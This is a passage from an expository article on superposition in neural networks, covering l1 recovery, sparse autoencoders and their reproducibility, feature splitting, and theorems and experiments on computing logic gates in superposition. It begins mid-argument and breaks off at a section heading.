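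Even when the explanation is unique, we still need a way to find it. Trying every set of active features is impractical, since there are about 10²³ ways to choose 10 features from 1,000. The standard alternative is *l1 minimisation*, which selects the x with the smallest sum of absolute values among all those that satisfy Wx = h. A computer can do this efficiently, and the solution tends to have many entries that are exactly zero. In the colour example, the explanations of the point for (1, 1, 0) have the form (1 + t, 1 + t, t). If strengths can't be negative, t is at least 0, so the sum 2 + 3t is smallest at t = 0, which gives the correct answer, (1, 1, 0).

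In 2006, David Donoho and, separately, Emmanuel Candès, Terence Tao and their collaborators proved that l1 minimisation can exactly recover sparse vectors from a small number of linear measurements. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) states the result for neural networks that represent n features in d dimensions. If d is at least a constant times k log(n/k), there is a dictionary for which l1 minimisation exactly recovers every feature vector x with at most k active features.

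The usual proof requires the dictionary to have the *restricted isometry property*, which means that multiplying by W barely changes the length of any x with few active entries:

(1 − δ)‖x‖² ≤ ‖Wx‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖x‖²

Two inputs that each have k active features differ in at most 2k entries. If the property holds for 2k entries with δ below 1, the dictionary maps different inputs of this kind to different points, because it can't shrink their difference to zero. If δ is below √2 − 1, or about 0.41, l1 minimisation recovers the original input. Random dictionaries have this property with high probability once d is on the order of k log(n/k). The logarithm appears because the dictionary has to work for all of the roughly (n/k)ᵏ sets of k features, and the logarithm of that number is k log(n/k).

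*Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with a million features (n), 100 of them active at once (k). Here k log(n/k) is about 920, well below the 4,096 dimensions of a typical transformer's hidden layer. The 920 omits a constant factor, which was about 2 in the paper's simulations.

The theorem also affects how we should compare networks. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition* (Liu, Issa and colleagues, 2026) shows that two networks with the same features can have very different activations if they use different directions. For two independent random dictionaries, common similarity scores fall to about d/n, even if no information is lost. In the paper's simulations, some pairs of networks that shared only part of their features scored higher than pairs that shared all of them, because the pairs with identical features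 compressed them more heavily.

### Almost-orthogonal directions

A good dictionary keeps interference low, so its directions should be close to orthogonal. In d dimensions, at most d directions can be exactly orthogonal, but the number that can be almost orthogonal grows exponentially with d. For two random unit-length directions, the probability that their inner product exceeds ε in size is at most 2exp(−dε²/2). Summing this bound over all pairs shows that about exp(dε²/4) random directions can all be within ε of orthogonal to each other. With 4,096 dimensions, this guarantees about 28,000 directions for ε = 0.1 and about 6 × 10¹⁷ for ε = 0.2.

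The *coherence* μ of a dictionary is the largest absolute inner product between two different unit-length directions. It can't be arbitrarily small when n exceeds d. The diagonal entries of WᵀW are all 1, so they sum to n, and this is also the sum of the eigenvalues. At most d eigenvalues are nonzero, so their squares sum to at least n²/d. The squares of all the entries of WᵀW have the same sum. Subtracting the diagonal leaves at least n(n − d)/d for the n(n − 1) other entries, and the largest of these must be at least as large as the average. This gives the Welch bound:

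μ ≥ √((n − d) / (d(n − 1)))

When n is much larger than d, the bound is close to 1/√d. A dictionary that reaches the bound is an *equiangular tight frame*. Its directions all overlap equally in absolute value and together cover the space evenly. The three directions at 120 degrees are an example, since they overlap by 1/2 in absolute value, which is the bound for n = 3 and d = 2. A regular pentagon also covers the plane evenly, but its inner products are about 0.31 and −0.81, so its coherence is about 0.81, well above the bound of 0.61.

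If k features are active with strengths of at most 1 and the coherence is μ, the interference on any reading is at most kμ, which is small when k is well below 1/μ. The Welch bound limits 1/μ to at most about √d when n is large. In 4,096 dimensions, this guarantee therefore covers at most about 64 active features, though l1 minimisation may handle many more.

### What one ReLU layer recovers

The network in the 2022 toy model recovers its features with a single ReLU layer and no l1 solver. With the three directions 120 degrees apart, this layer recovers a single active feature exactly but halves the values of two features that are active at equal strength. It still identifies which two are active, because the third output is −1 before the ReLU sets it to zero. Doubling the output would correct the values when two features are active but make the value twice as large as it should be when only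 one is.

Features of unequal strength can cause a worse error. For strengths (1, 0.4, 0), the readings are 0.8, −0.1 and −0.7. The ReLU sets the negative readings to zero, so the weaker active feature is lost. In this dictionary, this happens whenever one active feature is at most half as strong as the other.

Ivanitskiy and colleagues avoid the problem of unequal feature strengths by making every feature either 0 or 1. They then determine when ReLU(WᵀWx + b) is positive for exactly the active features, both for random sets of active features and for the worst case.

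In the random case, each feature is active independently with probability q, so k = qn features are active on average. The bias subtracts a threshold of ½ and the average interference. If the dictionary covers the space evenly, the remaining interference on each reading has variance at most k/d. Recovery succeeds if this interference stays below ½ for all n features at once. The probability of a large deviation falls exponentially with d/k, so the layer finds the right set with high probability when k is well below d/log n and the coherence is well below 1/log n.

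A worst-case guarantee requires recovery to succeed for every set of up to k active features. The false reading of an inactive feature is highest when the k features with the largest positive overlaps with it are active. The reading of an active feature is lowest when the k − 1 other active features have the most negative overlaps with it. A threshold can separate the two exactly when, for every feature, its k largest positive overlaps plus the sizes of its k − 1 most negative overlaps sum to less than 1. Checking this only requires sorting the entries of WᵀW, whereas checking the restricted isometry property requires going through enormous numbers of sets. For the directions at 120 degrees, the sum is ½ when k = 2 and 1 when k = 3, so recovery is guaranteed for at most two active features.

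For an equiangular tight frame with n > d + 1, Ivanitskiy and colleagues prove that the worst-case limit on active features is 1/μ, rounded up, then halved and rounded down. This is about √d/2 when n is much larger than d. For random Gaussian dictionaries, they guarantee recovery up to the order of √(d/log n) active features and show that the limit can't exceed the order of √d. In one of their examples, a frame with 50 directions in 25 dimensions, every overlap is 1/7 or −1/7, so the worst-case limit is three active features. The layer still correctly recovers an input shown in the paper that has six.

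These theorems are more useful for predicting how capacity grows than for calculating actual numbers. For 4,096 dimensions and a million features, d/log n is about 300. But the theorem's formula guarantees recovery only up to an average of about 16 active features, even if we accept a 1 percent chance of failure and assume the lowest coherence the Welch bound allows. The worst-case theorem would guarantee 32 for an equiangular tight frame of that size, if one exists.

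### Why an l1 solver does better

Garg and colleagues prove a broader limit on simple readouts, which holds even when the readout directions differ from the feature directions. For feature strengths between −1 and 1, a linear readout that is accurate to within ε for every set of k active features requires d to be at least of the order of (k²/log k) log(n/k), and order k² log n is enough. With a million features and 100 active, the lower bound is about 20,000 dimensions, compared with 920 for l1 minimisation, again leaving out constants. They also show that adding a bias and an activation function to each reading doesn't significantly increase the number of features that can be read out.

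The ReLU in toy models helps a great deal on average, but it doesn't remove the k² requirement, which comes from having to handle every possible set of active features. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), works out the case of two features that are each 0 or 1 and share one dimension as an antipodal pair. A linear readout can explain at most half of either feature's variance, however rare the features are. A ReLU readout explains 1 − q/(1 − q) of it, where q is the probability that each feature is 1. At q = 0.01, that is about 99 percent.

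A readout needs far fewer dimensions if it only has to work for most sets of active features. Vompa (2026), in *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition*, fixes a set of k active features and then draws a random dictionary. Without noise, (2k/ε²) log(2n/p) dimensions keep every interference below ε with probability at least 1 − p. This grows with k instead of k², so for typical sets a one-layer readout needs at most a logarithmic factor more dimensions than the l1 solver. The sets it fails on are rare if features are independent, but features in real text occur together, so some of those sets could be common.

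The solver has an advantage because it can correct for interference between features. A ReLU layer estimates each feature from a single reading and cannot subtract what the other active features contributed to it. An iterative method starts with the same estimates, subtracts their contribution from h, takes new readings from the remainder and adds them to the estimates. For the strengths (1, 1, 0), the estimates of both active features go from ½ to ¾ to ⅞ and approach 1. For (1, 0.4, 0), the first step gives 0.8 and 0 for the active features, as the ReLU layer did. The second step gives 0.8 and 0.3, which recovers the missing feature, and later steps approach the correct values. Standard algorithms for l1 problems repeat steps like these, with a small threshold that favours solutions with few active features.

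### From sparse coding to sparse autoencoders

Interpretability researchers don't know a language model's dictionary in advance. In 1996, the neuroscientists Bruno Olshausen and David Field showed how to learn a dictionary from data. They represented small patches of natural images as sums of a few learned patterns, and the patterns resembled the edges that cells in the visual cortex respond to. Their method alternates between finding a few active patterns for each patch and adjusting the patterns to reduce the error.

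Language researchers later applied sparse coding to word embeddings, as Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025) recount in *From superposition to sparse codes*. In 2012, Murphy and colleagues converted word vectors into non-negative codes with few active entries. In a test of whether people could interpret individual dimensions, precision rose from 46 to 92 percent. In 2015, Faruqui and colleagues asked people to spot the word that didn't belong in a list drawn from a single dimension. Accuracy was 57 percent for the original vectors and 71 percent for the sparse codes. In 2018, Arora and colleagues proposed a theory of why the vector of a word with several meanings should be close to a weighted sum of vectors for those meanings. They could decompose "tie" into directions related to clothing and match results. By 2021, other researchers had applied sparse coding to the internal activations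 of BERT, a transformer.

In 2023, several groups, including one at the AI company Anthropic, replaced the slow search for active features with a small neural network. This is a *sparse autoencoder* (SAE). Its encoder turns the activations h into a long list of values z, and its decoder rebuilds h from them:

z = ReLU(Eh + b),  h′ = Vz + c

The columns of V are the learned dictionary. Each entry of z is a *latent*, which researchers hope will correspond to one feature. Training minimises the average of

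‖h − h′‖² + λ Σⱼ zⱼ

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the l1 penalty, which favours few active latents. The columns of V must have unit length, since otherwise training could reduce the penalty by making V larger and z smaller.

The penalty makes the SAE systematically underestimate the values of its latents. If a single latent should have the value s, minimising (s − z)² + λz gives z = s − λ/2. The TopK SAE, a popular variant, drops the penalty and keeps only the k largest latents for each input.

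An SAE computes z in one pass instead of solving a new problem for every input. *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) describes this as giving up some precision to save computation. The encoder has the form of the one-layer readout above, and Vompa compares it to a single step of an iterative algorithm. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) gives a formal definition that treats the SAE as a fast approximation to sparse coding.

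Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) take their loss and large dictionary directly from sparse coding. Compressed sensing gave researchers a reason to expect that features could be recovered, but its theorems assume a known dictionary and a solver that works on each input separately, and an SAE has neither. Most theorems about SAEs came after researchers had applied SAEs to large language models, and many of them explain problems that experimenters had already found.

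### When an SAE finds the true features

A dictionary can reconstruct the activations well and still be wrong. For any invertible matrix M, the dictionary WM with strengths M⁻¹x produces the same activations as W with strengths x. Only the assumption that few features are active at once can rule out most of these alternatives. Classical results show that, under this assumption, data with enough different combinations of active features determine the true dictionary up to the order and scale of its directions, although a training method still has to find it.

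Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs*, designed what they believe is the first SAE training algorithm with a proof of recovery. They assume that each activation vector is a sum of a few unknown features with non-negative weights. During training, their algorithm adjusts each latent's bias to control how often it is active, instead of using an l1 penalty. They prove that it recovers all the features if the data follow their statistical model. A modified version worked well on language models with up to 1.5 billion parameters, where it learned more consistent features than TopK SAEs. The proof covers only the simpler algorithm on idealised data, so it doesn't show that the latents in those language models are the true features.

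The results are less encouraging for ordinary SAEs. In *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) study a simple SAE without biases or a penalty, whose encoder is the transpose of its decoder. If the true directions form antipodal pairs or polygons, using those directions as the dictionary is an optimal solution, but the latents can still have the wrong values. For example, with three directions at 120 degrees and strengths of 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3, the latents are 0.3, 0 and 0. They prove that recovery becomes exact only as the probability of a feature being active approaches zero, so that almost every input has at most one active feature.

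However, this example isn't an entirely fair test of the SAE. Strengths of 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3 land on the same point in the plane as 0.4, 0.2 and 0, so no decoder given only h could distinguish them. The paper's other main example, in which both members of an antipodal pair are active, has the same problem. A case like (1, 0.4, 0) is better evidence against the encoder, because an l1 solver recovers the strengths correctly and a single ReLU layer doesn't.

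Barin-Pacela and colleagues separated errors in the dictionary from errors in the encoder. They generated data from a known dictionary and left certain combinations of features out of the training set. For instance, feature 1 might appear with feature 2 during training but only with feature 3 in the test. An SAE could then learn to detect feature 1 partly from the presence of feature 2. They also gave an l1 solver the true dictionary and trained a simple classifier on the feature strengths it recovered. On the new combinations, the classifier could tell whether feature 1 was above 0.5 with about 97 percent accuracy, even with 10,000 features, so the information was present in the activations.

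They then kept the dictionary of a trained SAE and replaced only its encoder with the l1 solver. This made little difference, because many of the learned directions were wrong. Classical dictionary learning, which runs the solver during training as well, did much better with up to about 500 features. By 5,000 features it failed too, and its directions had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.25 with the true ones. More data helped classical dictionary learning but not the SAEs. In a test with 100 features, 10 of them active, in 47 dimensions, it recovered the features almost perfectly from 1,000 examples.

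Vompa suggests that the one-step encoder may explain why SAEs fail on new combinations. The swap experiment is evidence against this if we consider only how the encoder performs after training. But the encoder also affects which dictionary the SAE learns, so using a better encoder throughout training could still help. Vompa's own design attempts this by refining its estimate over several steps.

The true dictionary is unknown for real activations, so Barin-Pacela and colleagues measured how well a classifier could identify properties of a text from the latents. On Google's language model Gemma-2-2B, average accuracy over eight datasets was 95.8 percent for classical dictionary learning, 94.6 percent for a TopK SAE and 95.6 percent for the raw activations. The differences are small, and the tests included no deliberately withheld combinations. The results show that sparse coding is practical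 with a dictionary of 16,384 directions, but they provide little evidence about whether those directions are the true ones.

### Why features split

Experimenters noticed early on that larger SAEs often split a feature found by smaller ones into several. In a 2023 example, a latent for base64, a way of writing data as text, split into separate latents for digits, letters and encoded ASCII (plain text) characters in base64. In a related problem, *absorption*, a latent for a general property fails to activate on some inputs that have the property, because a more specific latent activates instead.

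The l1 penalty is enough to cause this. Suppose the model represents "base64" by a unit direction u and "digit in base64" by a perpendicular unit direction v, which is active only when u is. For a digit, the activations are u + v. With the dictionary {u, v}, the SAE uses two latents at strength 1, for a penalty of 2λ. If it replaces v with the combined direction (u + v)/√2, it uses only one latent at strength √2, for a penalty of about 1.41λ. Both reconstructions are perfect, so training favours the combined direction, and the general latent stays off for digits.

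*How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) derives conditions that every optimal dictionary must satisfy, whatever the data. One consequence is that no optimal latent can be active only when another latent is. An optimal SAE therefore can't keep a general feature and a more specific version of it as two separate latents, even if the model represents them separately, so feature splitting is not evidence that language models lack hierarchies. Dorrell also shows that in an extremely wide SAE, splitting continues until every direction in which the data lie has its own latent, so splitting doesn't naturally stop at the right features as the SAE gets wider.

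The conditions describe an ideal SAE whose encoder always finds the best latents. Real SAEs satisfied them on their training data, but violated them more on datasets that were less similar to it. The theory explains behaviour researchers had already observed and gives them a test of whether an SAE suits a new dataset.

### Whether two runs find the same features

If an SAE recovered the true features, retraining it from different random weights should give the same ones. To compare two runs, researchers pair the latents of one with those of the other and count a match when their directions are similar enough. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026), for example, requires a cosine similarity above 0.7, and its stricter measure applies this to both the encoder and the decoder.

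Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, found that training runs of an SAE with 131,000 latents on one layer of Meta's language model Llama 3 8B shared only 30 percent of their features. TopK SAEs were less consistent across runs than SAEs with an l1 penalty. They conclude that an SAE usefully decomposes the activations but shouldn't be taken as a complete list of the features a model uses.

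In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026), the share of SAE latents with a match in another run fell as the SAE grew, from 91.8 percent with 512 latents to 87.0 percent with 4,096 and 54.5 percent with 32,768. The largest SAE also allowed twice as many active latents per input, so the number of latents may not explain the whole drop.

Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) study the causes of this disagreement mathematically in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*. They prove that for some dictionaries, two SAEs can use the same dictionary and reconstruct the data equally well while activating different latents. They also prove that two runs must find nearly the same dictionary and activate nearly the same latents if three conditions hold: a weaker form of the restricted isometry property holds for the combinations of latents that actually occur, those combinations are varied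 enough, and the reconstruction error is small. The disagreement between the runs goes to zero as the error does.

Nelson and colleagues used this analysis to change the SAE in three ways. Ordinary latents can't be negative, so SAEs often learn a direction and its opposite as separate latents. Such a pair has nearly the maximum coherence, which puts it outside the classical theory, so they allowed latents to take negative values. They also added a penalty that discourages overlap between latents that tend to be active together, and gave the encoder five steps instead of one.

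Nelson and colleagues measured agreement between two runs by dividing the number of latents active in both by the number active in either. On synthetic data with 4,096 random directions in 768 dimensions, agreement rose from 0.11 for a standard TopK SAE to 0.997 with all the changes combined. On Pythia-160M, a small language model, the standard SAE scored 0.40. Allowing negative values raised this to 0.63, but the version with all the changes scored only 0.38, even though it had the lowest reconstruction error. That error was still about 0.15, compared with 0.001 on the synthetic data, so it was far too large to meet the theorem's requirement. Nelson and colleagues attribute the remaining disagreement mainly to the difficulty of training.

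Some of the disagreement may also matter less than it appears to. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) estimated how likely each latent is to reappear in a new run. The stable latents accounted for most of the SAE's ability to reconstruct the activations and preserve the model's predictions. The unstable ones had little effect individually and mostly responded to rare details of spelling or format. The paper also used a synthetic model to show how such latents can arise. When a group of true features lies in a low-dimensional subspace, different runs find the same subspace but learn different directions within it. Matching latents one at a time counts this as a failure, even though the subspace is the same.

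## How can a network compute with features in superposition?

Researchers recover stored features with an l1 solver or a sparse autoencoder, but the network has to use them with one layer of weights and ReLUs at a time. For example, a language model might store "this text is in French" and "this text is a question" along overlapping directions, and then need a new feature for questions in French. Representational superposition only means storing more features than there are dimensions. In *computation in superposition*, a layer computes more new features than it has neurons.

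Elhage and colleagues trained networks to output absolute values and showed that one neuron can help compute two functions, but they did not show how far this can go. In 2024, *Toward A Mathematical Framework for Computation in Superposition*, by Kaarel Hänni, Jake Mendel and Dmitry Vaintrob, proposed studying logic gates. The three then worked with Lawrence Chan to expand part of it into a formal paper about small networks that emulate whole circuits of gates.

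### What the next layer needs

A feature is linearly separable if some direction gives every input that has the feature a higher reading than every input that lacks it. This is a weak requirement, because the gap between the two groups can be arbitrarily small. Suppose the activations are two numbers x₁ and x₂ between −1 and 1, and the features are "x₁ is positive" and "x₂ is positive". Both are separable. Their AND is 1 when both features are present and 0 otherwise, so when x₂ is positive, it jumps from 0 to 1 as x₁ passes zero. A network with finite weights is continuous, so no layer can compute this AND to within a fixed error below ½.

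A layer can make the AND separable in this example, although Hänni and colleagues make the stronger claim that none can. The function x₁ − ReLU(x₁ − x₂) equals the smaller of the two numbers, which is positive exactly when both are. But the gap between the true and false cases is still arbitrarily small, so a little interference can flip the answer.

They therefore use a stricter criterion: a linear reading must be within ε of 1 when the feature is present and within ε of 0 when it is absent. If x and y are two such readings, ReLU(x + y − 1) is within 2ε of the AND of the two features, as long as ε is below ½. Another gate can use the result, but the error may double at each layer. An error of 0.01 could reach 0.64 after six layers, so a deep network needs some way to remove errors.

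### Every pair at once

One neuron can compute the AND of two binary features as ReLU(x + y − 1). With one neuron per pair, a layer would need 499,500 neurons to compute every pairwise AND of 1,000 features. Hänni and colleagues asked how many neurons a layer needs for the universal-AND task, in which at most k of the n features are active at once and a separate linear read-off for each pair must give its AND to within ε.

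In their solution, a random subset of the features feeds each neuron. Each feature feeds a given neuron with probability p and weight 1, and every neuron has a bias of −1. If cᵢ of the features that feed neuron i are active, its activation is

hᵢ = ReLU(cᵢ − 1)

The neuron therefore stays at 0 unless at least two of its features are active. To read the AND of features a and b, we average the activations of the about p²d neurons that receive input from both.

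If a and b are both active and no other active feature feeds these neurons, each neuron has an activation of 1, so the average is 1. Every other active feature adds 1 to the activation of about a fraction p of the neurons, so the average is too high by about (k − 2)p. If a is active and b is not, the average should be 0, but each of the other k − 1 active features raises about a fraction p of the neurons above zero, which gives an error of about (k − 1)p. If neither is active, a neuron activates only when at least two other active features feed it, so the error is only about k²p²/2.

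So p has to be small enough to keep kp below ε, but large enough that every pair of features shares many neurons. For 1,000 features with three active at a time, p = 0.05 and 40,000 neurons give each pair about 100 shared neurons and an expected error of at most 0.1. The one-per-pair solution needs about 12 times as many neurons. With 10,000 features, it would need about 50 million, while the random-subset layer would still have the same expected error with 40,000.

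With more pairs, some pair is more likely to be unlucky, so the theorem includes powers of log n. Hänni and colleagues set p to log²n/√d, which gives each pair about log⁴n shared neurons. For fixed k and ε, the required width then grows only as a power of log n. Shi and colleagues point out that this width can still be large. They give it as log⁸n/ε², up to a constant. For a million features and ε = 0.1, the formula without its constant gives about 2.5 × 10¹² neurons, using logarithms to base 2, while one neuron per pair would take only 5 × 10¹¹. The formula is therefore a guide to how the required width grows, not to how many neurons a real layer needs.

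### Random weights already compute ANDs

Hänni and colleagues also show that the weights can be drawn at random from a normal distribution, with the biases set to zero, instead of being designed. To read the AND of a and b, one adds the activations of the neurons whose weights from a and b have the same sign, and subtracts the activations of those whose weights have opposite signs.

If b is inactive, its weights don't affect the activations, so their signs divide the neurons at random and the total is close to zero. The same is true if a is inactive. If both are active, weights with the same sign reinforce each other and weights with opposite signs partly cancel. With standard normal weights and no other active features, the average activation is about 0.80 for neurons with matching signs and 0.33 for the others. Dividing the total by its expected value then gives a reading close to 1. For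 fixed k, the error shrinks roughly as 1/√d. The method also works when the inputs are in superposition, and n can then be any fixed power of d.

This is a problem for probes, the linear classifiers that researchers use to read concepts from activations. As Shi and colleagues note, a probe for the AND of two features can succeed on a random layer. Its success on a trained model therefore doesn't show that the model learned to compute that AND or that later layers use it.

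### Deeper circuits and error correction

The random-subset construction assumes that each neuron receives the features directly. If they arrive in superposition, their values must be estimated from the activations, and interference adds an error of about 1/√d to each estimate when k is fixed. About pn features feed each neuron, so if the errors have random signs, their sum is about √(pn/d). Since p is roughly 1/√d, this sum is small only when d is larger than n^(2/3), ignoring powers of log n.

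To stop errors from growing with depth, Hänni and colleagues place an error-correcting layer after each layer of gates. Its main component is a function that rounds its input:

3 ReLU(x − ⅓) − 3 ReLU(x − ⅔)

This function is 0 for x below ⅓ and 1 for x above ⅔, so it turns 0.2 into 0 and 0.9 into 1. The layer reads every feature and writes it as +1 or −1 into a small random set of neurons. A staircase made of several such functions then rounds each neuron's value to the nearest whole number between −2 and 2. The random signs matter because all activations are non-negative after a ReLU layer. The directions of different features therefore tend to overlap positively, and without new signs their errors could add up instead of cancelling.

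Rounding fails if the errors in one neuron add up to more than ⅓. To prevent this, d must again be above roughly n^(2/3). Rounding can also fail if three or more active features write to the same neuron, but this affects few neurons when k is small. A network with 2L layers can alternate gates and corrections to emulate a circuit of depth L with n features per layer. The network's width is about n^(2/3)k², and the emulation works on all but a negligible fraction of inputs. If we ignore constants and logarithms, a network of width 4,096 could run a circuit with about 262,000 features per layer. Shi and colleagues caution that the argument is a proof sketch with draft supporting material.

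For a single layer whose inputs are in superposition, the paper's abstract gives a width of n^(2/3), while its second theorem gives √n. The two are compatible, because if √n neurons are enough, then so are n^(2/3). The theorem covers one layer and lets the designer choose how the inputs are encoded. The exponent 2/3 comes from deep circuits, where each layer's output must be clean enough for the next, and the abstract appears to use that figure for single layers too. The random-weight result shows that √n is not a minimum for the universal-AND task.

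### Why the number of neurons can't shrink indefinitely

Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, proved the first lower bounds for this kind of computation. Their basic argument relies on counting functions. In a fixed architecture, each setting of the parameters gives one function, so if the architecture has to be able to compute N different functions, nearly all of them need about log₂N bits of parameters.

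A layer might have to compute 1,000 ANDs in a given order, each of two features chosen from 1,000. Each output has 499,500 possible pairs, so there are roughly 499,500¹⁰⁰⁰ different tasks. Specifying one of them takes about 19,000 bits. At 8 bits per parameter, that is about 2,400 parameters, enough to fill one 49-by-49 matrix.

In general, computing n′ new features takes at least on the order of n′ log n′ bits. If the network has a constant number of square weight matrices and a constant number of bits per weight, its width must be at least on the order of √(n′ log n′). So d neurons can compute at most about d²/log d new features, or about 1.4 million for 4,096 neurons, ignoring the constant factor. Storing n′ features requires only on the order of log n′ neurons, exponentially fewer than computing them requires.

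The bound also holds for networks that make some mistakes. If a network can be wrong on a fraction ε of inputs, the same parameters might approximate two different functions that agree on almost all inputs. Adler and Shavit therefore count only functions that differ on more than a fraction 2ε of inputs, and there are still enough of these to prove the bound.

The random-subset layer computes about n²/2 ANDs with far fewer neurons, which seems to break the bound. Adler and Shavit acknowledge this and explain that the layer's inputs and outputs are not in superposition. The counting argument also suggests that so few neurons can be enough because the universal-AND task requires the AND of every pair, which leaves only one function to compute for each n. Everything specific to a pair is in its read-off, which can have up to d weights that don't count towards the layer's width.

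Adler and Shavit also designed a network that nearly reaches their bound, with about √n′ log n′ neurons and a constant number of layers. In its simplest version, each AND gets its own random set of neurons. Each active input feature adds 1 to every neuron in the set, and a bias of −1 makes these neurons positive only if both features are active. Hänni and colleagues instead give each feature a random set of neurons and read the AND where two sets overlap. Separate sets for each AND work well when a feature is part of few ANDs, and overlapping sets work better when it is part of many, so Adler and Shavit's full network uses both. Its answers are exact, so its layers can be chained without accumulating errors. However, the main proof covers at most two active features, and the number of neurons grows exponentially with k.

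### Counting errors and forbidding them

The results above leave out constants. *Two Geometries of Computation in Superposition* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) finds exact constants for a more limited problem. A d-dimensional vector stores n binary features along random directions, and a random k of them are active. Each pair of features has its own unit, which computes their AND by adding the two readings and applying a threshold to the sum. Here d limits only the width of the stored vector, not the number of units, which can be as large as the number of pairs.

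Without interference, the sum is 0, 1 or 2, so an obvious threshold is 1.5. The interference has a variance of about k/d in each reading and 2k/d in the sum. Most errors come from pairs with exactly one active feature. There are about kn of these pairs, and each causes an error if its interference exceeds ½, which has a probability of roughly exp(−d/16k). The expected number of errors therefore goes to zero when d is above 16k log(kn), which is about 16k log n if log k is much smaller than log n.

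We could instead require that, with probability close to 1, no unit makes an error. This takes half as many dimensions. The kn pairs are made from k active and n inactive readings. The largest interference among the n inactive readings is about √(2(k/d) log n), and the largest among the k active ones is much smaller. The sum of these two maxima stays below ½ when d is above 8k log n.

Counting errors is stricter because the errors cluster. If one active feature has an unusually high reading, many of the pairs it belongs to can fail together. Such cases are rare, but each one adds so many errors that the average can be huge even when almost every draw has none. In one of Li and colleagues' simulations, all 4,096 random draws had no errors, while the exact expected number of errors was about 2.8 × 10¹⁹. That simulation used about 10¹⁹² features, far more than any real network could have. With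 about 10¹² features, the two criteria were much closer.

The "two geometries" of the title are a ball and a box. We can plot each pair with one active feature as a point, with the interference in the active feature's reading on one axis and in the inactive feature's reading on the other. If all kn points were independent, they would fill a disc. But they combine k values on one axis with n values on the other, so they fill a rectangle inside the disc. A unit fails when the sum of its two coordinates is too large. The disc extends further than the rectangle in that diagonal direction, unless k and n are of similar size on a logarithmic scale.

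Raising the threshold saves more dimensions. Only about k²/2 pairs have both features active, far fewer than the roughly kn pairs with one active feature, so they are less likely to include an extreme case. The threshold can therefore move from 1.5 towards 2. In the limit, this doubles the margin for pairs with one active feature, so the required number of dimensions falls by a factor of four.

| Requirement | Threshold of 1.5 | Best threshold |
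|---|---|---|
| Expected number of errors near zero | 16k log n | 4k log n |
| Probably no errors at all | 8k log n | 2k log n |

These values apply when log k is negligible compared with log n, which is unlikely in practice. For a million features with 100 active, the full formulas give about 29,500 and 21,500 dimensions for the first row, and 27,500 and 20,600 for the second, so the differences are much smaller than a factor of eight. Identifying individual features with a threshold needs only about 6,900 dimensions in this case. A network could therefore use fewer dimensions by first recovering the features and then computing their ANDs in a later layer. These results assume that the active features are random. If someone who knows the directions can choose the active features, the number of dimensions needed rises to the order of k² log n, at least when log k is small compared with log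 n.

### Compressed computation

All of these networks have designed or random weights. In 2025, Dan Braun and colleagues trained a network that seemed to compute in superposition. It had 50 ReLU neurons and 100 input features, few of which were active at once, and had to compute the ReLU of each feature. One neuron can do this for one feature, so the network could compute 50 features perfectly and ignore the other 50. That would give an average loss of about 0.083 per feature, after dividing by the probability that a feature is active. The trained network had a lower loss, and Braun and colleagues called this *compressed computation*.

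Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, traced this advantage to a detail of the architecture. The network first mapped the 100 features to random directions in 1,000 dimensions. It then added the neurons' output to a copy of the input, and had to produce x + ReLU(x). But the random directions overlap slightly, so the copy that came back was x − Mx, where M is a matrix of small errors. The neurons therefore had to supply

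ReLU(x) + Mx

and could lower the loss by fitting Mx, which is linear, without computing more than 50 ReLUs.

To test this explanation, Bhagat and colleagues trained a simpler network on ReLU(x) + Mx and varied M. When few features were active and M was zero, the network did no better than it would by computing only half of the features. A network trained with a nonzero M also fell back to that level when they continued training it with M set to zero. For random matrices, the loss fell as the entries of M grew to about 0.03, which is also the typical overlap between random directions in 1,000 dimensions. The neurons mainly used the 50 directions in which M was largest. The "probably" in the title is fair, because weights built by hand from M reproduced the general pattern but not the full improvement.

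Changing the loss produced a different result. In *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) removed the copy of the input, so that M is zero, and trained the network to minimise the fourth power of the error instead of its square. Suppose a network can either get one feature exactly right and be wrong by 1 on another, or be wrong by 0.8 on both. The total squared error is 1 for the first option and 1.28 for the second, so squared error favours ignoring a feature. With the fourth power, the totals are 1 and 0.82, which favours spreading the error across both features. A high power is also closer to the theorems' criterion, which limits the largest error.

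When two features were active on average, the network trained on squared error still computed half of the features and ignored the rest. The network trained on the fourth power of the error computed all 100 about equally well, and its fourth-power loss was about 28 times lower than the loss from computing only half. Exponents from 2.5 to 8 gave similarly even errors across features.

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim also explained most of how this network works. Each feature has its own set of five to seven neurons, and each neuron belongs to the sets of 10 to 12 features. A feature's weights are about 0.34 into the neurons in its set and −0.02 into the others. If the feature is positive, only its own neurons become active, and the output weights map this pattern back to the feature. If it is negative, its own neurons stay at zero and the others receive only a weak signal. When the researchers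 moved one feature's activations onto another feature's neurons, the second feature's output was always the largest.

They then rebuilt the network using only the sets and three numbers (the two input weights and an output scale). Its loss was only 1.13 times that of the trained network. Sets they designed themselves did about as well, so the exact sets don't seem to matter much. The trained network also shrinks its outputs to about 81 percent of the correct value, which reduces interference with inactive features.

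This is much stronger evidence than a low loss alone, and the sets resemble Hänni and colleagues' random subsets. But the network computes only twice as many functions as it has neurons, far from the ratios in the theorems. In a larger version with 1,000 features and 500 neurons, the researchers checked only that the errors were evenly spread. Language models minimise neither of these losses, so it is also unclear which of the two behaviours to expect from them.

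### Learned circuits for universal AND

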